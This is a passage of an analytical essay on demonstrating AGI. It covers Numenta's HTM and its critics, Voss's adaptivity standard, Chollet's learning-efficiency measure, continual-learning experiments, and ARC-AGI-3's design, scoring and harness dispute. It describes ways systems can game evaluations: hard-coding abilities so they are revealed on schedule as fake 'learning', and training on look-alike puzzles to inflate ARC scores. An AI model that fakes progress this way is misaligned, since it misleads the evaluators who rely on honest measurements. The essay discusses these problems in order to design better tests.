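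In one stress test, they gradually distorted a drawing from the category "b" into one from the category "p". The program answered correctly near each end, but in between it named various objects that were neither.

### The limits Numenta acknowledged, and an outside test

Hawkins and George were fairly open about HTM's limits. It had trouble learning any object whose parts it had not already seen. It needed experience of dogs or similar animals facing both ways to recognise that a dog facing left and a dog facing right were the same kind of thing. If someone scrambled the pixels from the camera, HTM would learn nothing, because it started by detecting patterns among neighbouring pixels.

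In May 2007 Numenta published a list of limits in its software. A blogger who followed the company summarised the list in a page of posts headed *Singularity Summit speech by Demis Hassabis* (2010). Two of the limits concerned time, which the theory treats as essential. The software used time only for learning, so it recognised an object from a single snapshot, and even in learning it considered only the current moment and the one before. Its nodes also had hard boundaries, which made it worse at handling shifted images, and storing patterns took too much memory for large problems.

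That August, Bruce Bobier, a computer scientist at the University of Guelph, published one of the first independent tests, *Handwritten Digit Recognition using Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (2007). He wanted to know whether Numenta's software could reach 95% accuracy on a standard collection of handwritten digits from the United States Postal Service, with 7,291 images for training and 2,007 for testing. He converted the images to black and white and enlarged them to 32 by 32 pixels, the format the software required.

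With its default settings, the software read 1,791 of the test digits correctly, or 89.24%. Bobier then changed how different two patterns could be before the software stored them separately, and the score rose to 1,932, or 96.26%. He tried seven combinations of settings, and only this one passed 95%. Because he chose these settings by their score on the test images, 96.26% is probably a little too high.

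He compared it with five other methods, whose published scores ran from 96.05% to 98.9%. (His comparison table gives HTM 92.26%, apparently a misprint.) At its best, HTM made 75 errors, while a method scoring 98.9% would make about 22. The comparison is rough, since most researchers used the original grey images, which contain more information. Still, this was a respectable result for new software on images that its makers had not chosen. It shows that the method worked on more than tidy right angles, but not that HTM captured something about recognition that other methods lacked.

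### From one patch of cortex to the whole

The line drawings seemed important because of an argument about the brain. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle had observed that the cortex has much the same structure everywhere. Hawkins and George went further and stated as established fact that vision, hearing, touch, language and behaviour all come from a single algorithm applied to different inputs. They said that HTM reproduced this algorithm. If both claims were true, success in vision would also be evidence about language and planning.

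Eric Baum, a computer scientist, doubted that the cortex's uniform appearance meant that it runs a single algorithm throughout. He emailed an objection to Hawkins but received no answer. In February 2007 he posted the objection to the AGI community's mailing list, where Aki (2007) quoted it in full. Baum pointed out that an engineer who wanted a thinking supercomputer would probably connect thousands of identical processors. The machine would look uniform even though every processor could be running a different program. Another member, identified only as Josh, made the same point, writing that Mountcastle's observation would also hold if each column of cortex were a general-purpose processor.

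Baum's second reason came from biology. Evolution often copies a useful part and then modifies the copies. The same genes lay out arms and legs, and later adjustments produce fingers on one and toes on the other. He asked why the visual and auditory cortex should be any different.

Baum's remaining argument came from learning theory. To generalise from examples, a learner has to find a compact description of them. In its general form this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Evolution had far more time and computation for it than any one brain has, so Baum expected it to have built in many biases, or initial assumptions about the world, that make learning feasible. Hawkins had admitted that his approach would be hopeless without one such bias, the map that keeps neighbouring points of an image next to each other in the cortex,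 but Baum saw no reason why it should be the only one.

The argument from learning theory now looks weaker. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and real-world problems may be easier. Companies also now train much the same kind of network on text, images and sound, with fewer built-in assumptions than Baum thought necessary, although they use enormous amounts of data and computing power. But even if one learning method works for many kinds of data, the cortex may not use one. Baum's supercomputer example still shows that a uniform appearance is poor evidence for a common algorithm.

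Even if the cortex has a common algorithm, the drawing program was weak evidence that HTM had captured it. Sequences and feedback from higher levels are important in the theory, but George and Hawkins left both out of the program. They wrote that using the full theory could only improve its performance, though feedback can also reinforce a wrong first guess. They also supplied the labels for the middle level, where, according to the theory, the system can discover objects by itself. A commenter on Numenta's launch in Slashdot's *Palm Founders Form AI Company* wrote that HTM sounded like several existing kinds of neural network. The methods in Bobier's comparison recognised digits at least about as well without a theory of the cortex. Someone could have built a working recogniser of line drawings whether or not the theory was true, so the likelihood ratio was not far above 1.

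A better test would have been to run the same program, with the same settings, on speech or weather data. Bobier's results suggest that the program might have performed poorly. Moving from drawings of objects to drawings of digits is a small change, yet using the default settings on the digits lowered the software's score by seven percentage points.

### Was vision a fair place to start?

There is a good case for using line drawings as a proof of concept. General object recognition was still an unsolved problem in 2007, so the task was not easy. Neuroscientists know more about the visual cortex than about most other regions, pictures are easy to obtain, and anyone can check the answers. Most importantly, every sense has to recognise the same thing under changing conditions. A listener knows a tune in a new key, and a reader knows a word in strange handwriting. If a theory of the cortex can't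 explain how people recognise a shifted line, there is little reason to trust its account of language. *A respectful critique* warns that the number of stored patterns could grow exponentially with curves, colours and dirt, but defends the drawings as a first prototype meant to illustrate an idea, which seems right.

The task was an odd sample of what the cortex does, though, even according to the theory itself. Hawkins and George wrote that recognising a picture flashed on a screen is a special case, and that ordinary seeing depends on inputs that change over time. They listed four functions of HTM: discovering causes, inferring them from new input, predicting, and directing behaviour. The drawing program partly demonstrated the first two.

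In a 2010 talk, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, praised brain-inspired systems such as HTM for their progress in perception, but said that nobody yet knew how to get from sensory knowledge to concepts. The blogger who reported the talk was not persuaded, arguing that everything people know comes from experience, so a tall enough hierarchy might go from edges to faces to ideas like love without any clear break. That could be true, but a three-level program that sorts drawings is not evidence for or against it.

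Other AGI researchers asked for something different. Goertzel (2007) described an AGI as a system that can reflect on itself and "creatively learn and adapt", and Voss's essay in The Kurzweil Library likewise called for a highly adaptive system. The drawing program, by contrast, chose from a fixed list of 91 answers. *Learn Like A Human*, a 2007 article by Hawkins, claimed that HTMs learn in much the same way as children, but a child who has learned 91 objects can do more with them than name them.

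The doubts also compound, because the argument needs both assumptions to be true. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the cortex runs a single learning algorithm and, if it does, a 50% chance that recognising still pictures is a fair sample of its work. Then the argument has at most a 25% chance of being sound, however well the software recognises drawings.

### The first-step fallacy

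*Jeff Hawkins and AI* (Halelamien, 2005) quotes a calculation that Keith Henson posted to a futurist mailing list in March 2005. Henson reckoned that Hawkins and George had covered 1/400 of the area of the cortex. He concluded that if their program ran at close to human speed on an ordinary computer, human-level AI was only a few years away. On this view, the remaining task was to obtain about 400 times as much computing power.

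The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had called this kind of reasoning the first-step fallacy. It assumes that a first success lies on a continuous path to the goal, so that only more steps of the same kind remain. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, adopted the phrase and wrote that climbing a hill gives no assurance that one will reach the sky by continuing. His brother Stuart compared the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

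Bar-Hillel knew the problem from machine translation, where he was one of the first full-time researchers. In 1960 he gave the example "The box was in the pen", about a child's toy box. Translating it requires knowing that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Early programs had made progress by adding words and grammar rules, but no amount of either would supply that knowledge.

Extrapolating from a first step is reasonable when the remaining steps pose the same difficulty on a larger scale and someone has measured how the difficulty grows. For HTM, the relevant measure was the number of patterns. A patch of 4 by 4 pixels has 65,536 possible patterns, and a patch of 10 by 10 has 2^100, or about 10^30. Hawkins and George proposed that a node keep only the 50 or 100 most common patterns and that objects share them. If this works, accuracy should hold up with modest amounts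 of memory as the pictures become larger and messier. Reporting memory use and errors at five picture sizes would have tested this. The drawing experiment used one size and one set of objects, so it could not show how memory use and errors change as the pictures grow.

Such measurements would still have covered only recognition. Henson's calculation also assumed that the other 399 parts of the cortex were like the first, which Baum disputed.

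### What became of the programme

HTM did find some uses. *Singularity Summit speech by Demis Hassabis* mentions a pedestrian detector for a carmaker that was 96 to 97% accurate in early tests, and a surveillance product from Vitamin D that could pick out people in video. In one study of character recognition, HTM ranked in the middle of the methods tested. Maltoni, who wrote his own version and improved the grouping, found that it compared favourably with other methods on three sets of line drawings, though he thought it was still at an early stage.

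In 2009 Numenta's researchers decided that their learning algorithms had shortcomings they could not overcome, and they returned to studying the brain for new ideas. *HTM Cortical Learning Algorithms* presents the replacements, which could learn long sequences and could learn and recognise at the same time. But the new software needed so much computing power that it was hard to scale up, and in November 2010 the company put its work on vision aside for problems such as predicting web clicks and detecting credit card fraud.

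George left that year and founded Vicarious, which started with computer vision. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dileep George*, he moved from HTM to a different design, the recursive cortical network, but still used the brain as his guide.

Some of the ideas the drawing program illustrated did scale. Maltoni placed HTM in a family of layered systems that detect small features, pool the variants of each, and combine the results into larger features. Convolutional networks, which belong to the same family, came to dominate image recognition in the 2010s. They learned mostly from labelled still pictures, without the films that were supposed to be essential. The 2004 program could therefore reasonably be taken as a proof of concept for layered recognition, as could several earlier programs.

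The theory of the cortex changed more than the engineering did. According to a reply in a later thread on Numenta's forum, *A different point of view on building AI system*, the company's current work on sensing and movement "has no hierarchy" because its researchers found that each region of the cortex does much more by itself than they expected.

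## Adaptivity and how it could be shown

Hawkins and George's program had finished learning before it was tested on new drawings, whereas Peter Voss wanted to demonstrate the learning itself. In his 2002 essay in The Kurzweil Library, he wrote that the mark of a generally intelligent system is the ability to acquire and improve skills, regardless of how many it already has. He had founded the company Adaptive A.I. the year before, and the essay describes a prototype that he hoped would be a proof of concept for AGI.

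He required the learning to be autonomous, goal-directed and adaptive. The system had to learn from its own experiments as well as from teachers, select the data relevant to its current goals from far more than it could process, and adjust when its goals or surroundings changed.

He added that flexibility varies in scope and permanence. A gosling that treats the first moving thing it sees as its mother has learned something lasting but very narrow. Someone who works out how to open an unfamiliar gate shows much wider flexibility, even if they have forgotten how by evening.

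### Why Voss wanted a general prototype before a useful one

Voss thought that designing a system to be general weakens its performance on individual tasks. If IBM's engineers had also designed Deep Blue to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose illness, he wrote, it would not have become chess champion. An early general system will therefore tend to lose to a specialised one, and a company that needs customers has a reason to add special-purpose code. The product may then work well, but the intelligence in it is the programmers'. Voss and Jovanović (2023) later called this "external intelligence" in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, and they called the pressure that pushes even committed AGI projects toward it the "Narrow AI trap".

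Voss therefore kept his prototype as simple as he could. He worked with low-resolution data, left optimisation for later and used a simulated world instead of a robot. He cited Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking as evidence that high intelligence does not depend on full senses or movement. He also postponed language and logic. He thought the hard part of AGI was achieving the learning ability of a higher primate or a young child. He argued that evidence from genetics, developmental psychology and the evolutionary timetable suggests that only modest changes separate this ability from adult human thought.

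This last argument is the weakest part of the plan. Even if the changes were few, finding them could be most of the work, and Voss admitted that his claim that abstract thought needs no further basic functions was controversial. Progress since then has also come in a different order, with language models writing essays and computer programs before anyone had made them learn from daily experience as dependably as a dog does. His reasons for avoiding commercial applications have held up better, partly because of what happened to his own company.

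The prototype ran on one ordinary PC with a 2 GHz processor and 512 megabytes of memory. Voss reported that it could process several complex patterns per second with a database of over a million stored features. He described three tests in a flat simulated world:

- As a security monitor, the system would learn what a building normally looks like, learn some minor disturbances from samples, and raise the alarm at anything else.
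- As a sight assistant, it would learn spoken commands for moving an "eye" around several rooms, and the names of at least a hundred objects.
- As a maze explorer, it would discover which kinds of object helped or hindered it and find hidden rewards.

Voss conceded that other programs had done all this many times. What he considered unique was doing it "without any task-specific programming or parameterization".

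Readers had no way to check that. The essay specifies what the system must do in each test, but includes no scores, no count of the lessons it needed and no comparison with other programs. Voss also withheld some details of the algorithms as proprietary. Three hand-written routines, one for each test, could have produced the same behaviour, so a description of it provides almost no evidence of adaptivity. Voss could have provided good evidence without revealing his algorithms by letting outsiders test a sealed copy in a fourth simulated world to see whether it learned.

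According to Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI*, the company completed its first AGI engine in 2008. Voss said that selling products helped validate his approach but shifted the company's attention to specific solutions for customers, and that "our AGI research was essentially halted". He formed a new company in 2014 to resume it. In *The Secret is Out*, Voss says a prototype from around 2019 "delivered several impressive demos". By the standard he set in 2002, how a system acquired a skill matters more than how impressive the demo is.

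### Stored skill, robustness and retraining

Adaptivity is a system's ability to cope with new and changing requirements by learning, without anyone reprogramming it. Observers can easily mistake other things for adaptivity. Suppose a post office buys a machine that reads addresses and sorts letters.

On the first day, the machine sorts ten thousand typed letters without a mistake. It is using stored skill, which it learned at the factory, and would do just as well if it could never learn anything again.

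The machine then correctly reads a smudged address on a crooked label, which shows robustness to a small change. Reading the label did not change the machine, so the machine will read the next smudged label no better. The HTM program's tolerance for wobbly hand-drawn lines was also robustness.

The government now replaces all the postcodes, and letters go astray until the manufacturer collects examples of the new codes, trains a new version and installs it. Retraining by engineers restores performance, but people noticed the problem, chose the examples and decided when the new version was good enough. Bobier did similar work when he tried seven combinations of settings to improve HTM's reading of digits. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* describes a March 2026 paper in which Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik say that current AI depends on this kind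 of work by human experts. They propose a controller inside the system that would manage its learning and combine learning by observation with trial and error.

An adaptive machine would work out from the returned letters how the new codes divide up the country, and would sort better on Friday than it did on Monday without a visit from the manufacturer. To distinguish it from the retrained machine, an observer would need to see Monday's letters as well as Friday's and know what happened in between.

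### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

The machine's learning speed also matters, because a post office can't wait years for it to master the new codes. In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, still uses his definition and describes AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans".

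Besides the skill itself, Chollet's measure has four terms. The scope is the set of tasks under consideration. Priors are the useful knowledge about a task that a system has before it starts, whether from engineers or, in an animal, from evolution. Experience is the useful information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system practised. In simplified form, the measure is:

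$$I \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{T=1}^{n} S_T\,\frac{D_T}{P_T+E_T}$$

Here n is the number of tasks in the scope. For each task T, S is the value of the skill the system reaches, D is the generalisation difficulty, P is its priors and E is its experience. If the test only repeats the practice, D is zero, so even a perfect score adds nothing to the measure.

Chollet's full formula also averages over the courses of practice that could bring a system to the same skill. It defines D, P and E using the lengths of the shortest programs that solve the task from different starting information. No general method can calculate these lengths, so the formula is more useful for thinking about comparisons than for producing scores.

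Two hypothetical programs learn to sort unfamiliar symbols into families and reach equal skill on new symbols. Program A needs 10 trials and Program B needs 10,000. For simplicity, assume that each trial provides one unit of useful information, S is 1, D is 0.5, and each program has 10 units of relevant built-in knowledge.

| Program | Built-in knowledge (P) | Trials (E) | D / (P + E) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
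| A | 10 | 10 | 0.025 |
| B | 10 | 10,000 | 0.00005 |
| A, with far more built in | 20,000 | 10 | 0.000025 |

In the first two rows, A is about 500 times as efficient as B. The third row shows the result if A's developers had built in 20,000 units of knowledge about symbol families. A still learns in 10 trials, with the same learning curve, but is now only half as efficient as B. The two programs would be equally efficient if A had started with 10,000 units.

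A language model that picks up an invented notation from three examples looks like Program A. But its training data may have contained hundreds of similar notations, and outsiders have no good way to estimate its built-in knowledge. ARC Prize warns that developers can use unlimited priors or training data to give a system skill, which hides how well the system itself generalises. Chollet tried to limit this problem by basing the first ARC-AGI benchmark, the coloured-grid puzzles, on an explicit set of priors as close as possible to those people are born with.

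He wanted the tasks to be unknown to the developer as well as to the system. A chess program often meets positions that nobody has ever played, but its programmers expected this and wrote a search procedure to deal with them. If the organisers of a tournament announced on the morning of play that knights would move differently, the programmers' preparation would help much less, and a program that still learned to play well would deserve more of the credit.

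*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as one form of intelligence. That seems right. Chollet's measure counts a system's existing knowledge against it, though an employer would value that knowledge. The measure therefore suits a definition of AGI based on learning, but is little help in judging whether a system can do a job today.

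### Can a learning history be faked?

Richard Loosemore made a less formal proposal in 2011, in the comments below the essay by Goertzel and Wigmore. He suggested that anyone claiming to have an AGI should have to show its developmental history. A system that could make coffee in an unfamiliar house would interest him only if it could also show how it had learned a series of skills up to and including that one. He admitted that this was a gut feeling and that he could do little to make it more rigorous.

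Goertzel thought the idea sensible but open to gaming. Developers could program in the finished ability and have the system reveal it step by step as it "matured". They could then present this as a good model of how a child's brain develops.

A system that reveals stored abilities on schedule can look as if it is learning. This is a serious problem for any history of its progress that the developers write themselves or that outsiders merely watch, but it is less of a problem if outsiders choose the lessons. Suppose examiners teach one copy of a kitchen robot that coffee is in the blue tin and another copy that it is in the green one, then send both copies into a kitchen with both tins. The copies should reach for different tins if the robot learns, but they will reach for the same one if it is only revealing a stored ability.

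A developer who expected this test could include a variable in the program for the colour of the tin. The lessons must therefore be of a kind the developers did not foresee, as Chollet's condition also requires.

*AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related control for language models acting as agents. It keeps a later test the same and varies the experience before it. In one part, an agent can ask up to 20 questions to work out the explanation behind a strange story. It tries the story once without preparation and once, in a separate run, with records of six other stories and their solutions. The difference between the two scores shows how much the earlier stories helped.

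Of the five models in this part, only Qwen 3.6 Plus improved with preparation by an amount that chance was unlikely to explain, from 24.5 to 37.1 points out of 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score after preparation, 44.4, but it had scored 41.6 without any, so judging by final scores alone would have wrongly identified it as the best learner.

### Learning within a context and learning that lasts

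A language model stores what it learns during training in its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in its network. The weights normally stay fixed after release. What the model reads during a task goes into its context, the text it can use at one time. If a user explains an invented card game, the model may play it well for the rest of the conversation but have no record of it in the next.

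This can reasonably be called adaptivity, because the model handled a new requirement without being reprogrammed. A person with severe amnesia who learned the same game but forgot it overnight would still have shown intelligence while learning it. Chollet's simplified formula has no term for how long a skill lasts.

Voss's standard is stricter because he required learning to be cumulative. Voss and Jovanović object that almost all of a pre-trained model's knowledge is non-adaptive, since the model did not acquire it interactively or in real time. Cumulative learning also matters in practice. An assistant that has to reread a year of correspondence every morning will eventually run out of room or time, and it falls short of what employers expect of a new employee.

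Voss's own distinction between scope and permanence could settle most of this dispute. Learning in context is real adaptivity that can be wide in scope but has little permanence. Demonstrating it supports the claim that a system can cope with novelty within a session, but the claim that a system gets better at its work over months needs evidence of lasting learning.

*AhaBench* shows that learning in context also has limits. In another part of the benchmark, the agent attempts a mathematical computing problem, receives some teaching, and then has to solve the problem with new inputs. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new versions after receiving the answer, an explanation and working code, but only 6% after receiving the answer alone. When it had the code, the model mostly had to adapt a procedure it had been given. GPT-5.4 made better use of answers alone. On problems it answered under every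 condition, its success rate was 56.5% with no teaching, 73.9% with the answer alone and 95.7% with the full lesson.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that "today's frontier agents are not yet continual learners", meaning agents that keep turning experience into better performance. They did not test GPT-6 Astra, and every model they tested had fixed weights, so their results provide little evidence about systems that update themselves.

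Developers can make learning last without changing the model's weights by having the harness save notes for later tasks. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports a test of this with Mistral Large on 97 tasks, each attempted four times. The average success rate on a single attempt was 6.4% without a memory, 10.3% with stored experience and 17.0% with stored instruction. With a store built by another model, Sonnet, Mistral reached 28.9%. Saved notes can therefore improve results, but observers need to know who wrote them, because a person could also write an excellent set, and the system would then be following instructions that someone else had worked out.

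The alternative is to change the weights after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains the main obstacle, catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores many things it has learned in the same connections, so training it on something new can overwrite what it learned before. In people, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the cortex changes more slowly.

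*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B. In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. After each stage, the researchers tested it on all three subjects. These tests reveal forgetting, when scores on earlier subjects fall, and forward transfer, when earlier lessons improve performance on a subject the model has not yet studied.

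One method left the model's weights unchanged and repeatedly rewrote its instructions. It raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. Another method changed the weights while using the previous version of the model as a teacher, which kept the new version close to the previous one. Only this method finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

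The same caution can also keep a model from updating outdated facts, a failure the researchers call "catastrophic memorizing". They gave the model facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. It had to replace the outdated facts and leave the rest alone. Methods that learned from an earlier version of the model struggled to do this. A method that rewarded correct answers during practice did better, but it was sensitive to unreliable rewards. A good demonstration has to test for both kinds of failure, since a system could avoid one by committing the other.

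*An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes a more unusual experiment, in which a model with 27 billion weights examined its failures on mathematics problems and edited its own weights. The edit reportedly raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 unseen problems. It weakened a pattern that separated the model's finished answers from those that ran out of space. This looks more like fixing a bad habit than learning a new subject, but the model did the diagnosis, which engineers normally do.

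Researchers disagree about how hard the remaining problem is. Transformer reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, both consider the lack of continual learning a major bottleneck. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that the problem may be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The experiments with Qwen3-8B suggest that forgetting is less inevitable than Transformer implies, at least over three stages, but they are far from showing that a model can learn through a year of varied work.

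### A demonstration that would be hard to fake

Suppose a company claims that its system is adaptive. It gives outside examiners a sealed copy, including the harness and any memory store, and discloses what it can about the training data and built-in tools. Its engineers may not touch the system after that. The examiners wait until then to design the task.

The test is set in an invented harbour, where ships arrive carrying cargo with made-up labels and hidden rules determine which cargoes can share a warehouse. The system learns about its mistakes only from the bills for spoiled goods. Ten copies of the system run the harbour for a simulated month, five under each of two sets of rules. Another ten spend the month running a simulated greenhouse, and the last ten get no practice.

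All thirty copies then handle the same new ships under both sets of rules. If the system has only stored skill, the harbour copies will do no better than the unpractised ones. If the month of practice only made it familiar with simulated businesses, the greenhouse copies will do as well as the harbour copies. If the system has learned the rules, each harbour copy should do well under the rules it practised and, at first, worse under the others. A scripted improvement would not produce that pattern unless the developers had guessed the rules.

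Next, the examiners change one rule without telling the system. They count how many ships it takes each harbour copy to recover, and check whether it still follows the unchanged rules. Robustness alone won't be enough, because the old answer is now wrong.

After a month of other work, the examiners clear the copies' context and bring them back to the harbour, first with any notes they made for themselves and then without them. If performance collapses only when the notes are gone, the lasting learning was in the notes. That should still count if the system wrote the notes itself and could find the relevant ones among everything else it had saved. If the copies have to start again even with their notes, what they learned lasted only for the session. ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games, is closer to the first month in the harbour than to the return visit.

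Some people should also run the harbour, so the examiners can compare how many ships people and the system need to reach the same skill. Nobody could measure either's priors exactly, but invented labels and arbitrary rules would limit how much prior knowledge helps either. The company should also report how much computation the system used, because it might have simulated millions of harbours between one ship and the next.

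A system could pass every part of this test and still learn nothing in a kitchen, so the examiners would have to repeat the test in several environments that have little in common.

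## ARC-AGI-3, a test of adaptation to unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize announced on 25 March 2026, tests whether a system can learn a small computer game that nobody has explained to it. The system has to discover the rules by acting, as in the first month of the harbour test.

### Why the puzzles became games

The first two tests in the series, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025), used coloured-grid puzzles. People average about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old ones should not help. In the first competition, in 2020, the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best result was 53.5%, from models that continued training during the test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 now scores 98.5% on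 ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the new test, explains how developers can get round the puzzles. A model invents puzzles of the same type, solves them, and trains on the solutions that a program can verify. After millions of these, the model is familiar with the type of puzzle in the private set, even if it hasn't seen those exact puzzles. ARC Prize believes this has happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly treated the number 3 as green, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor its colour code.

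A puzzle also gives the solver all the information at once, whereas a player has to discover it during the game. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report, describes the move to games as the first major change of format since 2019. It lists exploration, planning, memory and goal acquisition among the abilities the games would require. Memory later became the subject of a dispute.

### How a game unfolds

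The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, which a language model receives as text. Depending on the game, the player may have up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so fast reactions don't help. ARC Prize's instructions to the model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest explains how to submit a move, but not what counts as winning.

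In an invented example, the first screen shows a small orange block with a notch in one side, grey walls and a striped square. The player explores by pressing the first key, and the block moves up one cell. After a few more moves, the player has a rough model of the game, in which four keys move the block, the fifth turns it, and walls stop it.

The player still has to work out the goal. It guesses that the block belongs on the striped square and moves it there, but nothing happens. Then it notices that the square also has a notch, which faces a different way from the block's. It turns the block to match, and the level ends.

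The second level adds a strip of floor that turns the block each time the block crosses it. In the fourth level, two blocks move together, so the player has to plan a route that brings both to their squares facing the right way. Later levels combine the rules from earlier ones, so a player who got through the first level by luck would be stuck by the fourth.

### How ARC Prize built the games and tried them on people

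ARC Prize set up its own studio to make the games. Like the puzzles, the games assume only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real objects, and the designers avoided conventions such as green for "go".

To check that two games differed enough, the studio looked for a single program that could solve both. If this program was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. The studio also ran software that played at random for up to a million moves. It accepted a level if random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 tries, although it allowed a higher rate on the easy first level.

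The finished test has 135 games in three sets. The 25 public games only demonstrate the format, and ARC Prize does not count scores on them as progress toward AGI. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves. The other 110 games are harder and mostly use rules that do not appear in the public games.

Half of those 110 games form the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses for the official scores of commercial models. These models run on their makers' servers, so ARC Prize has to send the games there to test them, which creates a small risk of a leak. ARC Prize guards the other 55 more tightly and uses them for its competition.

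For the human tests, 486 members of the public came to a centre in San Francisco and tried 414 candidate games. ARC Prize paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people attempted each game once, without instructions. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people in ten solved each one. A typical person would probably fail some of them.

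### The scoring rule, and how it changed

For each level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the system took with a human baseline and squares the result:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here h is the human baseline and a is the system's number of actions. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores 25% for that level; if it takes 50, it scores 4%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so time spent thinking between moves doesn't lower the score.

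Squaring makes trying everything a poor strategy. A preview competition in 2025 had shown that this strategy was a real concern. The winner, which scored 12.58% on hidden games, used a small network to learn which actions would change the screen, then tried as many actions as possible in the hope of hitting a winning combination. To save money, ARC Prize now also stops a model when it has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

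Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it needed twice as many actions on those three, it would score 10%. The overall score is the average across all games.

The overall score therefore combines how far a system gets with how efficiently it plays. A system could score 62.7% by finishing every game with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on 62.7% of the games and scoring zero on the rest.

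Descriptions of the baseline differ because ARC Prize changed it. At the launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, it was the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could score above 100%. The revised paper of 20 April instead ranks the people who completed a level and takes the upper median, which means the third-best of four or five. It also allows a level to score up to 115%, so an efficient level can make up for a clumsy one, though a game still can't exceed 100%. (The printed formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow about 132%.)

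Both changes help the systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50% between the two versions, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. An easier baseline cannot explain that drop, so something else must also have changed.

Human scores are also disputed. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, writes that humans reliably score above 90%. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but its estimate fits the scoring rules better, because some testers never finished and anyone slower than the baseline loses points quickly through the squaring.

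### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% | Standard |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | Standard |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
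| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 72.44% | not stated |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 97.46% | not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.72% | not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 99.09% | not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 100.00% | not stated |

The scores from 28 September onward come from an ARC Prize results table that gives one figure per model and does not name the harness. Its figure for GPT-6 is 99.95%, which must come from the Provider Adapter. The other near-perfect scores may well come from similar setups, so comparing Argon's 97.46% with Astra's 62.7% does not show that Google's model is far better.

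Not every recent model that does well on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles also does well on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

### Memory and the harness dispute

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to how ARC Prize's harness handled memory.

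The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its earlier moves and some short notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 screens. A person takes about 50 actions to finish one level of a public game, so the harness could have dropped the start of such a level before Sol reached the end.

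OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's earlier thinking in the record. The second, compaction, summarises the record when it grows too long instead of cutting off its beginning. Together they raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much text. Neither setting contains any information about the games.

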